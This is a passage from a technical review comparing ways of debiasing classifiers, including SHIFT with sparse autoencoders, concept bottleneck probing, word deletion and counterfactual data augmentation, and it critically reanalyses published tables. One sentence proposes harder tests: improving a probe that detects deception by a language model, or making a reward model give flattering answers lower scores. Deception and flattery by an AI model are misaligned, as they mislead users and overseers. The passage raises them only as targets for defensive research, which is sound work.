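| Method | Information beyond the ambiguous set | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
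| Original probe | none | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Random ablation | SAEs | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 20 keywords about the professions | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | SAEs and a person's judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | SAEs and a person's judgement | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Neuron skyline | gender labels on the balanced set | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
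| Feature skyline | SAEs and gender labels on the balanced set | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Oracle | profession labels on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Since the four groups are equally large, the profession accuracy P and the gender accuracy G determine how well the classifier does on the groups that match the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and on those that don't:

$$\text{matching} = P + G - 50, \qquad \text{mismatched} = P - G + 50$$

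The original probe averages 99.3 percent accuracy on the matching groups and 24.5 percent on the mismatched ones, so it misclassifies about three quarters of the female professors and male nurses. SHIFT raises the mismatched average to 84.5 percent and lowers the matching average to 92.5 percent. After retraining, the averages are 91.1 percent on the mismatched groups and 95.1 percent on the matching ones, so retraining did not make the probe rely on gender again.

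Marks and colleagues write on their project page that SHIFT achieves the same performance as training on a balanced dataset. This is true of average accuracy (93.1 against 93.0 percent), but on the worst group, SHIFT with retraining is still 2.9 points behind the oracle.

The feature skyline's worst-group accuracy of 62.9 percent looks wrong. If the four groups are equal in size, a profession accuracy of 88.5 percent and a gender accuracy of 54.3 percent mean that the mismatched groups average 84.2 percent. Even if one of them were at 100 percent, the other would be at 68.4, and both matching groups would have to be higher than that. Slightly different test samples could explain the errors of a few tenths of a point in other rows of the paper, but not a gap of 5.5 points. The table is therefore poor evidence that a person's choice of latents beats the skyline's by 13 points on the worst group.

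### What the other methods knew

*Concept bottleneck probing* has the fairest claim to being a rival, because it uses no labels beyond the ambiguous set and no data in which gender and profession come apart. Marks and colleagues adapted it from a method for medical images. It works as follows:

1. Write down keywords for the intended task. They used twenty, ten for nursing (such as "hospital", "triage" and "medication") and ten for academia (such as "tenure", "faculty" and "sabbatical").
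2. Run each keyword through Pythia-70M, take the activations at its last token, and subtract the average over all twenty keywords. The result is a concept vector **c**ᵢ.
3. Describe each biography by twenty numbers, the cosine similarities between its averaged activations **x** and the concept vectors:

$$z_i = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{c}_i}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{c}_i\|}$$

4. Fit a linear probe to these twenty numbers on the ambiguous set.

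The probe can use only what the similarities preserve. None of the keywords mentions gender, but a biography full of "she" and "her" may still lie closer to "nurse" than one full of "he" and "his", and any such difference helps the probe predict the training labels. That probably explains the remaining gender accuracy of 60.1 percent.

SHIFT and concept bottleneck probing both require someone who knows what the classifier is for. With SHIFT, this person inspects 67 latents from trained SAEs, while with concept bottleneck probing, they write a list of twenty words. SHIFT takes more work, but on Pythia-70M its worst-group accuracy is 8 points higher without retraining and 21 points higher with it.

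The two *skylines* are meant as upper reference points for SHIFT without retraining, and both use labels from the test data. Instead of relying on a human judge, the feature skyline ablates the 55 latents in the circuit that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced set. This requires gender labels for the same biographies on which Marks and colleagues test the classifier.

SHIFT and the feature skyline have the same profession accuracy, and Marks and colleagues conclude that their judgement picked the best latents, or nearly the best. The comparison isn't very demanding, because both methods remove 55 of the same 67 latents and so must agree on at least 43. A random choice of 55 from the circuit would include about 45 of the 55 that Marks and colleagues judged irrelevant.

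The random ablation doesn't test how much human judgement adds once the circuit has narrowed the choice, because it evidently draws latents from the whole dictionary instead of the circuit. Most latents in the dictionary are inactive on most inputs, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. The result therefore shows only that removing 55 arbitrary latents is harmless. Ablating random subsets of the circuit's 67 latents would have been a better control.

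The neuron skyline sets 55 neurons to their averages, again chosen with gender labels from the balanced set. It does much worse than SHIFT. Marks and colleagues say this is because the neurons most involved in predicting gender are also useful for predicting profession. They also planned to run SHIFT itself on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. When they asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of the units in this task from 0 to 100, neurons averaged 36.0 and latents 81.5.

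However, limiting both skylines to 55 units may put neurons at a disadvantage. In the same paper's experiment on subject-verb agreement, ablating a few latents destroyed Pythia-70M's performance, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons. A skyline with several hundred neurons might have removed more of the gender signal, possibly along with more of the profession signal.

The table omits Group DRO and JTT because, as Marks and colleagues argue, such methods need disambiguating data, and the ambiguous set has none. This is a good reason to leave them out of this comparison, but it also means the experiment can't show whether SHIFT would beat them on ordinary data with some counterexamples.

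The oracle in the table is close to DFR, since it is a linear probe fitted to balanced data on top of an unchanged network. So with enough balanced biographies, a plain probe does at least as well as SHIFT. Marks and colleagues don't test how many biographies the probe needs. If a few hundred were enough, labelling them could well be easier than training SAEs and reading latents.

### Which latents did the work

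The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* split the 55 ablated latents into 10 from the SAE at the embedding layer and 45 from SAEs at later layers.

| Ablated latents | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| The 10 at the embedding layer | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| The other 45 | 84 | 58.5 |

Ablating the ten embedding latents alone gives about nine tenths of the full improvement, both in profession accuracy and on the worst group. Ablating only the other 45 gives about two thirds of the improvement on the worst group. The shares add up to more than one because ablating either set removes some of the same information. For example, a later-layer latent that responds to women's biographies gets much of its input from words like "she", and ablating the embedding latents already removes that input.

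At the embedding layer, no information has passed between words, so each position's activations depend only on its own token. A latent at that layer can respond to "she" or "her", but not to the fact that a passage is about a woman. Ablating it is therefore similar to deleting those words from the text.

Karvonen and colleagues report the same pattern in an appendix, with profession accuracies for SAEs at different places:

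| Where they ablated latents | Profession |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59 |
| Embedding layer and layers 0 to 4 | 88 |
| Embedding layer only | 86 |
| Layers 0 to 4 | 84 |
| Layers 3 and 4 | 81 |
| Layers 3 and 4, one SAE per layer | 79 |
| Layer 4, one TopK SAE | 90 |

The last row uses a TopK SAE, a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the most active latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need a penalty to keep activations sparse. With this one SAE, Karvonen and colleagues did slightly better than with the original 16, even though they trained it on a tenth as much text.

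That SAE sits at the layer the linear probe reads, so ablating its latents changes only the probe's input. A moderately good dictionary at that layer is enough to keep the probe from using gender, which suggests that the task doesn't need a circuit running through the whole network.

In a reply beneath the post, a commenter separates two questions that the original experiment could answer. The first is whether SHIFT works as intended. It could have failed if the ablations had left enough gender information for retraining to find, but it didn't. The second is whether SHIFT beats simpler methods with access to the same information. The commenter concedes that it doesn't, since removing gendered words works about as well. They worry that SHIFT may succeed on these biographies only because it amounts to removing words, in which case it could fail wherever removing words fails. They regard the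 results without embedding latents as very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally.

Accuracy without the embedding latents is 84 percent, far above the original probe, but latents in the early layers can also be little more than detectors for single words.

 

The reported accuracy of the unrepaired probe varies a little between accounts. It is 61.9 percent in both the preprint and the ICLR version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, 63 percent in the post on token-level features, which works from the preprint's second version, and 59 percent in Karvonen and colleagues' appendix table. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a probe with different settings for their automated score based on SHIFT, and its accuracy before repair was 72 percent. Such differences are to be expected when the training data doesn't distinguish gender from profession, because small changes in training can then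 change how much a probe relies on each. Since the starting accuracies differ, the gains from repair aren't directly comparable.

### Gemma-2-2B

For Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. They left out the embedding layer, for which only experimental SAEs were available. The circuit had 46 latents, and they judged 43 of them irrelevant.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
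|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random ablation | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Without retraining, SHIFT does much worse here than concept bottleneck probing. Its gender accuracy is close to 50 percent, so gender is no longer the problem. The mismatched groups average 74.5 percent, so if one is at 50, the other must be at 99. The matching groups average 77.5 percent. These figures fit a classifier that recognises nearly everyone in one profession but only about half the people in the other, whatever their gender.

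A likely cause is that removing 43 latents shifted the scores of all biographies in the same direction, while the probe's offset stayed the same. Retraining, the optional fourth step of SHIFT, can easily correct this and brings SHIFT level with the oracle, so the step is practically necessary on this model.

The baseline on Gemma-2-2B also depended partly on the choice of layer. Many layers did equally well on the ambiguous set, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to find the layer where the original probe generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. They disclose this and didn't use the balanced set to tune SHIFT itself. But with another layer, the original probe might have generalised better and left less for SHIFT to correct.

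Karvonen and colleagues found that their probes on Gemma-2-2B mostly picked up profession, not gender. One probe predicted profession with 86 percent accuracy before any repair. When they trained with large batches (many examples per training step), gender accuracy fell below 55 percent. For this model, ordinary training choices can remove much of the bias SHIFT was meant to fix. However, a builder with only the ambiguous set couldn't tell which choices had reduced it.

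### Later reruns

Researchers soon reused the experiment from *Sparse Feature Circuits* to test other SAEs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which proposes SAEs specialised for rare concepts, repeats the biography task without a human judge. It selects latents as the feature skyline does, by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, and tries ablating between 1 and 200 of them. The paper reports that the resulting classifier depends less on gender than one produced with concept bottleneck probing. However, the selection used gender labels on balanced data and concept bottleneck probing did not, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better when both have the same labels and data.

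*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive rerun. Its method, CircuitLasso, replaces the first step of SHIFT with a regression. It fits a linear classifier to the latents of a single layer, averaged over the words of each biography, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. A person then reviews the latents with the largest weights and sets the gender-related ones to zero.

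SHIFT turns the edited latents back into activations and passes those to the probe, while CircuitLasso feeds the latents directly to the classifier. CircuitLasso therefore leaves out the SAE's error term and any gender information it carries.

Yin and colleagues also added Gemma-2-9B, a larger model from the same family. Each cell gives profession accuracy and then worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
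|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| Linear probing on latents | 84.0 / 70.0 | 90.5 / 87.5 | 95.0 / 91.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
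| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Oracle | 93.0 / 91.4 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

The Pythia-70M column is not an independent check of SHIFT. Yin and colleagues probably copied its accuracies for the original probe, concept bottleneck probing and SHIFT from Marks and colleagues, since the numbers are identical even though Yin and colleagues list 49 selected latents for SHIFT and Marks and colleagues ablated 55. The Gemma-2-2B figures differ from the earlier ones but show the same pattern, with poor results before retraining and good ones after it.

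The linear probing row is hard to interpret. Yin and colleagues describe this baseline as a probe on the same latents "with zero ablation to eliminate the irrelevant features". That could mean they set the irrelevant latents to zero or ablated nothing. The first seems more likely, since little would otherwise keep a probe trained on the ambiguous set from using gender.

Yin and colleagues mainly claim that CircuitLasso is faster, and treat any gain in accuracy as a side benefit. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to find the latents, while SHIFT took 908. Neither figure includes the time a person needs to interpret the latents (59 for CircuitLasso and 71 for SHIFT), which is probably longer than the time either method took to find them.

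Concept bottleneck probing improves a good deal as the models get larger. Its worst-group accuracy is 21 points below that of SHIFT with retraining on Pythia-70M and about 6 points below on Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-2-9B, it is 1.2 points above SHIFT with retraining and level with retrained CircuitLasso. The table has no error bars, so the order at the top could easily change in another run. Still, on the largest model tested in these papers, a probe whose inputs measure only how close a biography is to twenty words about nursing and academia does about as well on the worst group as one that relies on an SAE and a person to read its latents.

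## Deleting words and adding counterfactual examples

Most of SHIFT's effect on the biographies came from ten embedding latents that respond to single words, so deleting those words might work as well. The post on token-level features tests this by removing pronouns and gendered honorifics from the ambiguous set and training a linear probe on the remaining text, still averaging the activations over all tokens.

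### Deleting gendered words from the biographies

The probe on layer 1 of Pythia-70M reached 93.7 percent profession accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2 percent worst-group accuracy. This matches SHIFT after retraining, without an SAE or a person to read latents. The only extra information it needs is a short list of words and the judgement that gender shouldn't count, and SHIFT needs that judgement too.

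On layer 4, where Marks and colleagues put their probe, the same deletions gave only 86.5 percent. This is close to the post's result for ablating only the ten embedding latents, which makes sense if the two edits remove much the same information. But it is well below the result for SHIFT with retraining, so deletion matches SHIFT only when the probe is on a different layer.

The deletions leave some signs of gender in the text, which probably explains the difference. One biography in the post describes a nurse named Alison as "the mother of two", and deleting pronouns and honorifics removes neither "Alison" nor "mother". At layer 1, such words are still fairly isolated clues. By layer 4, the network has had more layers in which to combine them into a general sign that the passage is about a woman. That sign may then appear at many positions and weigh more in the average.

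Someone with only the ambiguous set would struggle to discover that layer 1 is the better choice. In held-out biographies from that set, a first name predicts the label about as well as it predicts gender. Choosing the layer by accuracy on those biographies, as Marks and colleagues did, could therefore favour a layer that predicts gender well from names.

The post reports that another language model's embeddings alone are enough. A probe on the averaged embeddings, trained on the ambiguous set with the gendered words removed, reached 92.7 percent. An oracle probe on the same kind of input reached 89 percent, but the post compares the two on a single random seed, so the oracle's lower score may well be luck. Pythia's embeddings worked less well.

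A probe of this kind can't use context at all. If a biography has n tokens and **e**(tᵢ) is the embedding of the i-th, the probe computes

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{e}(t_i)\Big) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}(t_i) + b.$$

The probe gives each token a fixed score, **w**·**e**(tᵢ), regardless of the surrounding tokens, and averages the scores, so it amounts to a weighted word list.

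The task is easy because single words are enough to tell professors from nurses, and a small set of other words carries most of the information about gender. Any method that finds and suppresses the gendered words will do well, even if it hasn't found a more abstract representation of gender in the network. The experiment therefore can't show whether SHIFT would work on a cue that isn't tied to specific words.

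The post also concludes that the dataset is a poor test, not that SHIFT is a bad method. It proposes harder tests, such as using SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception by a language model, or to make a reward model (a network that scores answers during training) give flattering answers lower scores. Deleting a fixed list of words would probably not help much with either.

### The reply from Sam Marks

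Sam Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, conceded in a comment that SHIFT doesn't beat simpler methods on this task. He still holds that SHIFT works as intended, and he names one advantage it has over deleting words. Someone reading latents may find a cue that nobody had noticed, but a word list requires knowing the cue already.

In a later comment, however, Marks writes that he isn't sure interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, is useful for discovering spurious correlations. The experiment impressed him because SHIFT removed a known cue without labelled data that isolates it. He knew of only one other technique that could do this, the concept bottleneck. Word deletion can do it too, at least on these biographies. Marks takes this as a sign that the task was easier than expected. He is now less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder task, but he thinks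 the conceptual argument still holds.

The argument still holds, but it now lacks an example in which there is no disambiguating data, a word list fails and SHIFT succeeds. Marks also counts the deletion result as one of several findings that should lower expectations of interpretability as a whole, because it beats simple baselines on fewer tasks than he had thought.

As a better test, he suggests the Amazon reviews task from Karvonen and colleagues' *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, which requires separating a review's sentiment from the product's category. A large share of the nouns reveal the category, so nobody could write a complete list of the words to delete. This makes deletion by hand harder, but it may not make deletion in general much harder, because a program given category labels could count which words are typical of each category and remove them. If SHIFT did better than hand-written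 lists on this task, it might still only be having the same effect as deleting words.

### Swapping and rewriting text

Deletion removes information from the training examples, while counterfactual augmentation adds new examples. An editor can change the cue and keep the label, turning a male professor's biography into a female professor's. The editor can also keep the cue and change both the intended signal and the label, turning the male professor's biography into a male nurse's. Making either edit to every example in the ambiguous set would fill both empty groups, so gender would no longer predict the label.

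An editor has to know that gender is the spurious cue before swapping it. Changing the profession instead, for example from professor to nurse, only requires knowing what distinguishes the professions and leaving everything else as it was. In principle, changing the profession breaks the link between the label and every spurious cue in the text, including cues nobody has noticed.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) describes early work on gender swapping. In 2018, Lu and colleagues wrote a program that exchanges each gendered word for its counterpart, so that "the doctor ran because he is late" is copied with "she" in place of "he". The program leaves names unchanged, even when a name and a swapped pronoun refer to the same person. Maudslay and colleagues added pairs of first names to the words to be swapped.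 In Spanish and Hebrew, other words must agree with a noun's gender, so Zmigrod and colleagues used a statistical model to infer which of them to change.

Kaushik and colleagues instead paid people to revise texts so that their labels changed. They drew 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half of them positive, and gave each to two crowdworkers. The workers had to reverse the review's sentiment, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. One changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", and another changed a description of an underwater world from fantastic to "supposed" to be fantastic. The researchers spent four weeks checking the results, rejected about 2 percent, and kept one revision for each of 2,440 reviews.

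In the pilot studies, a revision took about five minutes. At that rate, the 5,000 revisions of film reviews would have taken roughly 400 hours. The project cost $10,778, including a similar collection of sentence pairs.

A revised review keeps the words the worker didn't change, which come from a review with the opposite label. If "horror" goes with negative reviews in the original data, a negative horror review revised to be positive still contains the word. Accuracy on revised reviews is therefore roughly equivalent to accuracy on mismatched groups. The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT and for a linear classifier that sees only word frequencies.

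| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 revised | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

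The third and fourth rows are the fairest comparison because they have the same number of reviews. Replacing half the original reviews with revised ones lowers the linear classifier's score on original reviews by 1.4 points and raises its score on revised ones by 33. BERT's score on revised reviews rises by only 9 points, since it was already much higher. In the linear classifier, "romantic" had been a sign of a positive review and "horror" of a negative one, but neither word still predicted the label in the combined data.

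(A classifier that only sees word frequencies gets 80 percent on original reviews, so sentiment is also largely a matter of single words. This is another reason to doubt that the Amazon reviews task is far beyond the reach of word-level methods.)

Revised reviews might carry traces of the editing. BERT could tell them from originals 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing, so a network could in theory learn one rule for edited text and another for ordinary text. But training with revised reviews also improved accuracy on text that nobody had edited. BERT trained on half original and half revised film reviews reached 85.1 percent on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0 percent when trained on the same total number of reviews, all original. The gains on Twitter posts and Yelp reviews were about four points.

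### Where rewritten text fails to generalize

The results for natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI, were less encouraging. Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise pairs from SNLI, an older dataset of the same type. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them revised, scored 64.6 percent on pairs with a revised first sentence, while BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs scored 44.6 percent. On ordinary SNLI pairs, the model trained mostly on revised pairs did worse, scoring 73.5 percent against 77.8 percent.

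*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) trained classifiers on counterfactually revised pairs and tested them on other datasets. Adding revised pairs to a small training set helped only as much as adding a similar number of ordinary pairs, and sometimes made the classifier less robust on difficult examples. Editing old pairs therefore has no advantage over writing new ones if both take a worker about the same time.

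Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. The intended signal usually has several parts, and an editor who makes the smallest possible change touches only one of them. Suppose a classifier sees two features that belong to the intended signal and one spurious cue, that all three agree with the label in the original example, and that the editor flips the label by changing only the first feature:

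| | Label | Edited feature | Unedited feature | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Edited copy | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The last two columns are identical. The edit shows that the cue doesn't determine the label, but it also makes the unedited feature look just as irrelevant, and a linear model gives both a weight of zero. Joshi and He prove that such a model can do worse when trained with the edited data than without it if the edited features carry too little of the intended signal.

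Their example is a picture caption about two children eating pizza. If editors always create contradictions by changing "eating" to "drinking", the classifier learns to compare verbs. It may then miss a contradiction created by changing "two children" to "three children", which a classifier trained on ordinary data might have caught.

To test this on real edits, Joshi and He sorted the revised SNLI pairs by the kind of change and trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on one kind at a time. Each training set had 700 original pairs and their 700 edited versions. The baseline had 1,400 ordinary pairs. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

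| Trained on | Tested on replaced words | Tested on insertions | Tested on replaced phrases | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions helped with insertions but hurt performance on other kinds of edits, with a loss of 14 points on negations. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest category, transferred best to other kinds. The pattern was milder on a second dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Training on replaced words beat the baseline on every kind of edit, and only training on negations fell slightly below it on some kinds. With training set size held fixed, a greater variety of edits also gave higher accuracy on MultiNLI.

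Human editors can even strengthen a cue. Joshi and He found that the revised SNLI pairs made classifiers rely more on negation words, a cue also found in MultiNLI, probably because inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction. Telling editors to change only what is necessary doesn't prevent this, since each edit may be sensible and the pattern only appears across thousands of them.

Later papers try to produce more varied counterfactual examples with language models. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) retrieves naturally occurring sentences and puts them in the prompt of a large language model, which writes the edit. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allows much larger changes to a review than human editors made, and in some settings its generated reviews worked better as training data than the human-edited ones. *CoBA* (2025) breaks a text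 into subject-relation-object statements, alters them, and has a model write a new text from the result. It beat augmentation with minimal edits in most of its tests.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) also automates the search for the cue. It ranks pairs of adjacent words by how strongly they predict one label. A language model then rewrites examples that contain the top-ranked pairs, keeping the pair but changing the label, and a panel of other models checks each new version. This needs no human editor, but it can only find cues that consist of particular words, which deletion can also handle.

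*Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that augmentation can fail to make a classifier ignore a spurious cue if the model editing the texts infers the most likely context of each one. A model asked to turn a professor into a nurse might also change "he" to "she" if most nurses in its training data are women. The new example would then repeat the correlation between gender and occupation that it was meant to break.

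### Counterfactual images

Image generators now make it fairly easy to change the background of a photograph, which can't be done with a word list. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, locate the object in each training image with one network, cut it out with another, and generate four new backgrounds around it with a third. They train a ResNet-50 to produce similar activations for different versions of the same object, then fine-tune it with group DRO.

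On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.5 percent, not really different from 92.3 for DFR and 91.6 for group DRO. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the step that aligns the versions and ran group DRO directly on the generated images, they got 89.6 percent, less than the figure they list for group DRO without generated images. The method did better on MetaShift, a set of images of cats and dogs in different surroundings, with 81.7 percent against 72.8 for DFR. It uses group labels throughout, so it needs the generated images in addition to what group DRO requires.

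In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) try to avoid using group labels. They cluster the training images by content, train an image generator to imitate each cluster, and produce extra images mainly for the rare clusters. They also generate a balanced set for retraining the last layer with DFR. Worst-group accuracy was 89.5 percent on Waterbirds and 85.7 percent on CelebA.

Most of that gain comes from retraining the last layer. Adding the targeted images to the training set raised the worst-group accuracy of an ERM classifier only from 73.2 to 77.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 44.6 to 49.8 percent on CelebA. Retraining only the last layer on generated images achieved up to 88.6 percent on Waterbirds and 82.6 percent on CelebA. Untargeted images, made by prompting the generator with "a photo of" each class, slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets. Generated waterbirds will presumably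 tend to appear on water, as waterbirds usually do.

Luo and colleagues also report that DFR scores 82.6 percent on CelebA with their generated set and 62.8 percent with real balanced images. But they used a single random draw and left out DFR's usual penalty, and the full procedure reaches 88.3 percent with real images. Small differences between papers in this area deserve little trust. For the rival method DDB, Luo and colleagues report 93.0 percent on Waterbirds, while Yadav and colleagues report 88.4.

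### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

The methods so far decide what to edit by looking at the data. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) looks at the classifier instead, and asks what would change its mind. It is the method that Delzer and Bender found most consistent when training data was scarce and the cue was strong. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced it, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* develops it further. It works as follows:

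1. Take a training image and choose a class other than its own.
2. Use an image generator, steered by the classifier, to change the image as little as possible until the classifier assigns it to the other class.
3. Show both versions to a judge, called the teacher, who decides whether the property that defines the class has really changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the new image to the training set with the original label.
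5. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

Suppose a classifier treats being male as evidence against blond hair. The generator may change a blond woman's picture to "not blond" in this classifier's view by giving her a man's face and leaving her hair unchanged. The teacher still labels the picture "blond", so the training set gains a blond man, the group it lacked. The altered picture reveals that the classifier relies on gender, even if nobody suspected this beforehand.

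Validation accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop, because the validation images may contain the same cue. The researchers instead track the share of generated images in which the right property has changed, according to the teacher. A classifier that relies on the intended signal should produce mostly such images.

The main comparison uses five datasets, given here with the cue in parentheses: artificial squares (background brightness), smiling faces (a copyright tag), blond hair (gender), tissue slides that may show cancer (the hospital), and rat ovarian follicles (size, where the intended signal is the layers of cells). For the first four, the classifiers had 1,000 images in which cue and label had a correlation of 0.96. If both classes and both values of the cue are equally common, that leaves only about ten images in each rare group. The scores are percentages averaged over the four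 groups, so they are less informative about the worst group than the Waterbirds figures are.

| Dataset | No repair | Group DRO | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tissue | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

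(RR-ClArC penalises the classifier for being sensitive to the cue's direction in its activations.)

CFKD beats the better of group DRO and DFR by 33 points on the squares and 23 on the smiling faces, both of which have an artificial cue. On the other three datasets it is ahead by 2 to 6 points. On the two datasets where the paper varies the number of training images, DFR improves faster than CFKD as images are added but stays behind it. CFKD also works on those two when the correlation is perfect and the rare groups are empty, while DFR can't run without examples from those groups.

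The paper treats the other methods' perfect group labels as a disadvantage for CFKD. But in most of these experiments the teacher was a neural network trained on an extended dataset from which the researchers had removed the spurious correlation, so it had the same kind of information as an oracle. A builder with that network could use it as the classifier, and one with the dataset could run DFR on it. The comparison shows that CFKD can transfer a good teacher's knowledge to another network, but it is much weaker evidence of how CFKD would rank if every method had the same data.

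The only test with human teachers used the squares, with a milder correlation of 0.6. One round of their feedback clearly improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. So the teacher's judgement matters, and the improvement doesn't come just from adding images. It would be useful to test people on tissue slides, where it is harder to see whether the intended signal has changed.

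The image generator matters at least as much. With three other ways of producing the altered images, accuracy on the tissue slides was between 48.4 and 55.3 percent, no better than with no repair. CFKD's lead over DFR shrinks when the starting network is stronger. On the same slides, the lead was 6.8 points when the network had no earlier training and 1.6 points when the researchers fitted only a linear layer on top of UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images.

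CFKD should have an advantage over group DRO and DFR when there are several cues, because each additional cue divides the data into smaller groups for those two methods, while CFKD's generator can expose one cue after another. The paper makes this argument but has no experiment that varies the number of cues. Its closest evidence is that CFKD improves classifiers even when the known cue is uncorrelated with the label. The researchers attribute this improvement to unknown cues, but the teacher's additional training data could also explain it.

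### What each edit requires

| Edit | What a person supplies | Tools | Must the cue be known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | a list of words | none | yes |
| Swapping words | a list of word pairs, including names | grammar rules for some languages | yes |
| Rewriting towards another label | about five minutes per film review | none | no |
| Painting new backgrounds | the object's class and descriptions of new backgrounds | networks that locate, cut out and paint | yes |
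| CFKD | a verdict on each generated image | an image generator steered by the classifier | no |

A word list takes almost no effort to make, and where the cue consists of words, anything more elaborate is hard to justify. But a list can miss relevant words, as the names and "mother" in the biographies show. Of the two methods that don't require a known cue, rewriting takes hundreds of hours, and CFKD needs so many verdicts that the researchers call human teachers impractical for large experiments. The person who ran SHIFT on Pythia-70M had to judge 67 latents. For unfamiliar cues, SHIFT's advantage over editing the data, if it has one, may be that it saves human time, provided that someone has already trained the SAEs.

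Edited data has the advantage of being usable with more than one network. Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the same revised reviews, and anyone can train a newer one on them. A list of latents to ablate is useless for another network, or for a different SAE on the same network, so someone has to read the latents again. CFKD's images target one classifier's mistakes, but they are correctly labelled, so another classifier could learn from them too.

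Rewriting and CFKD also create disambiguating data, but a builder can sometimes find such data more easily than create it. A few hundred real biographies of female professors and male nurses would work for DFR, without any worry about an editor's habits or a generator's artefacts. Counterfactual examples make most sense when the missing groups are hard to find. For example, Le and colleagues could only obtain images of malignant lesions beside a coloured patch by pasting the patches in.

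## Plain probes and concept erasure against sparse-autoencoder features

A linear probe may still work when a cue doesn't consist of particular words. It can detect a concept in a network's activations and supply a direction to erase from them.

### SAE probes against logistic regression

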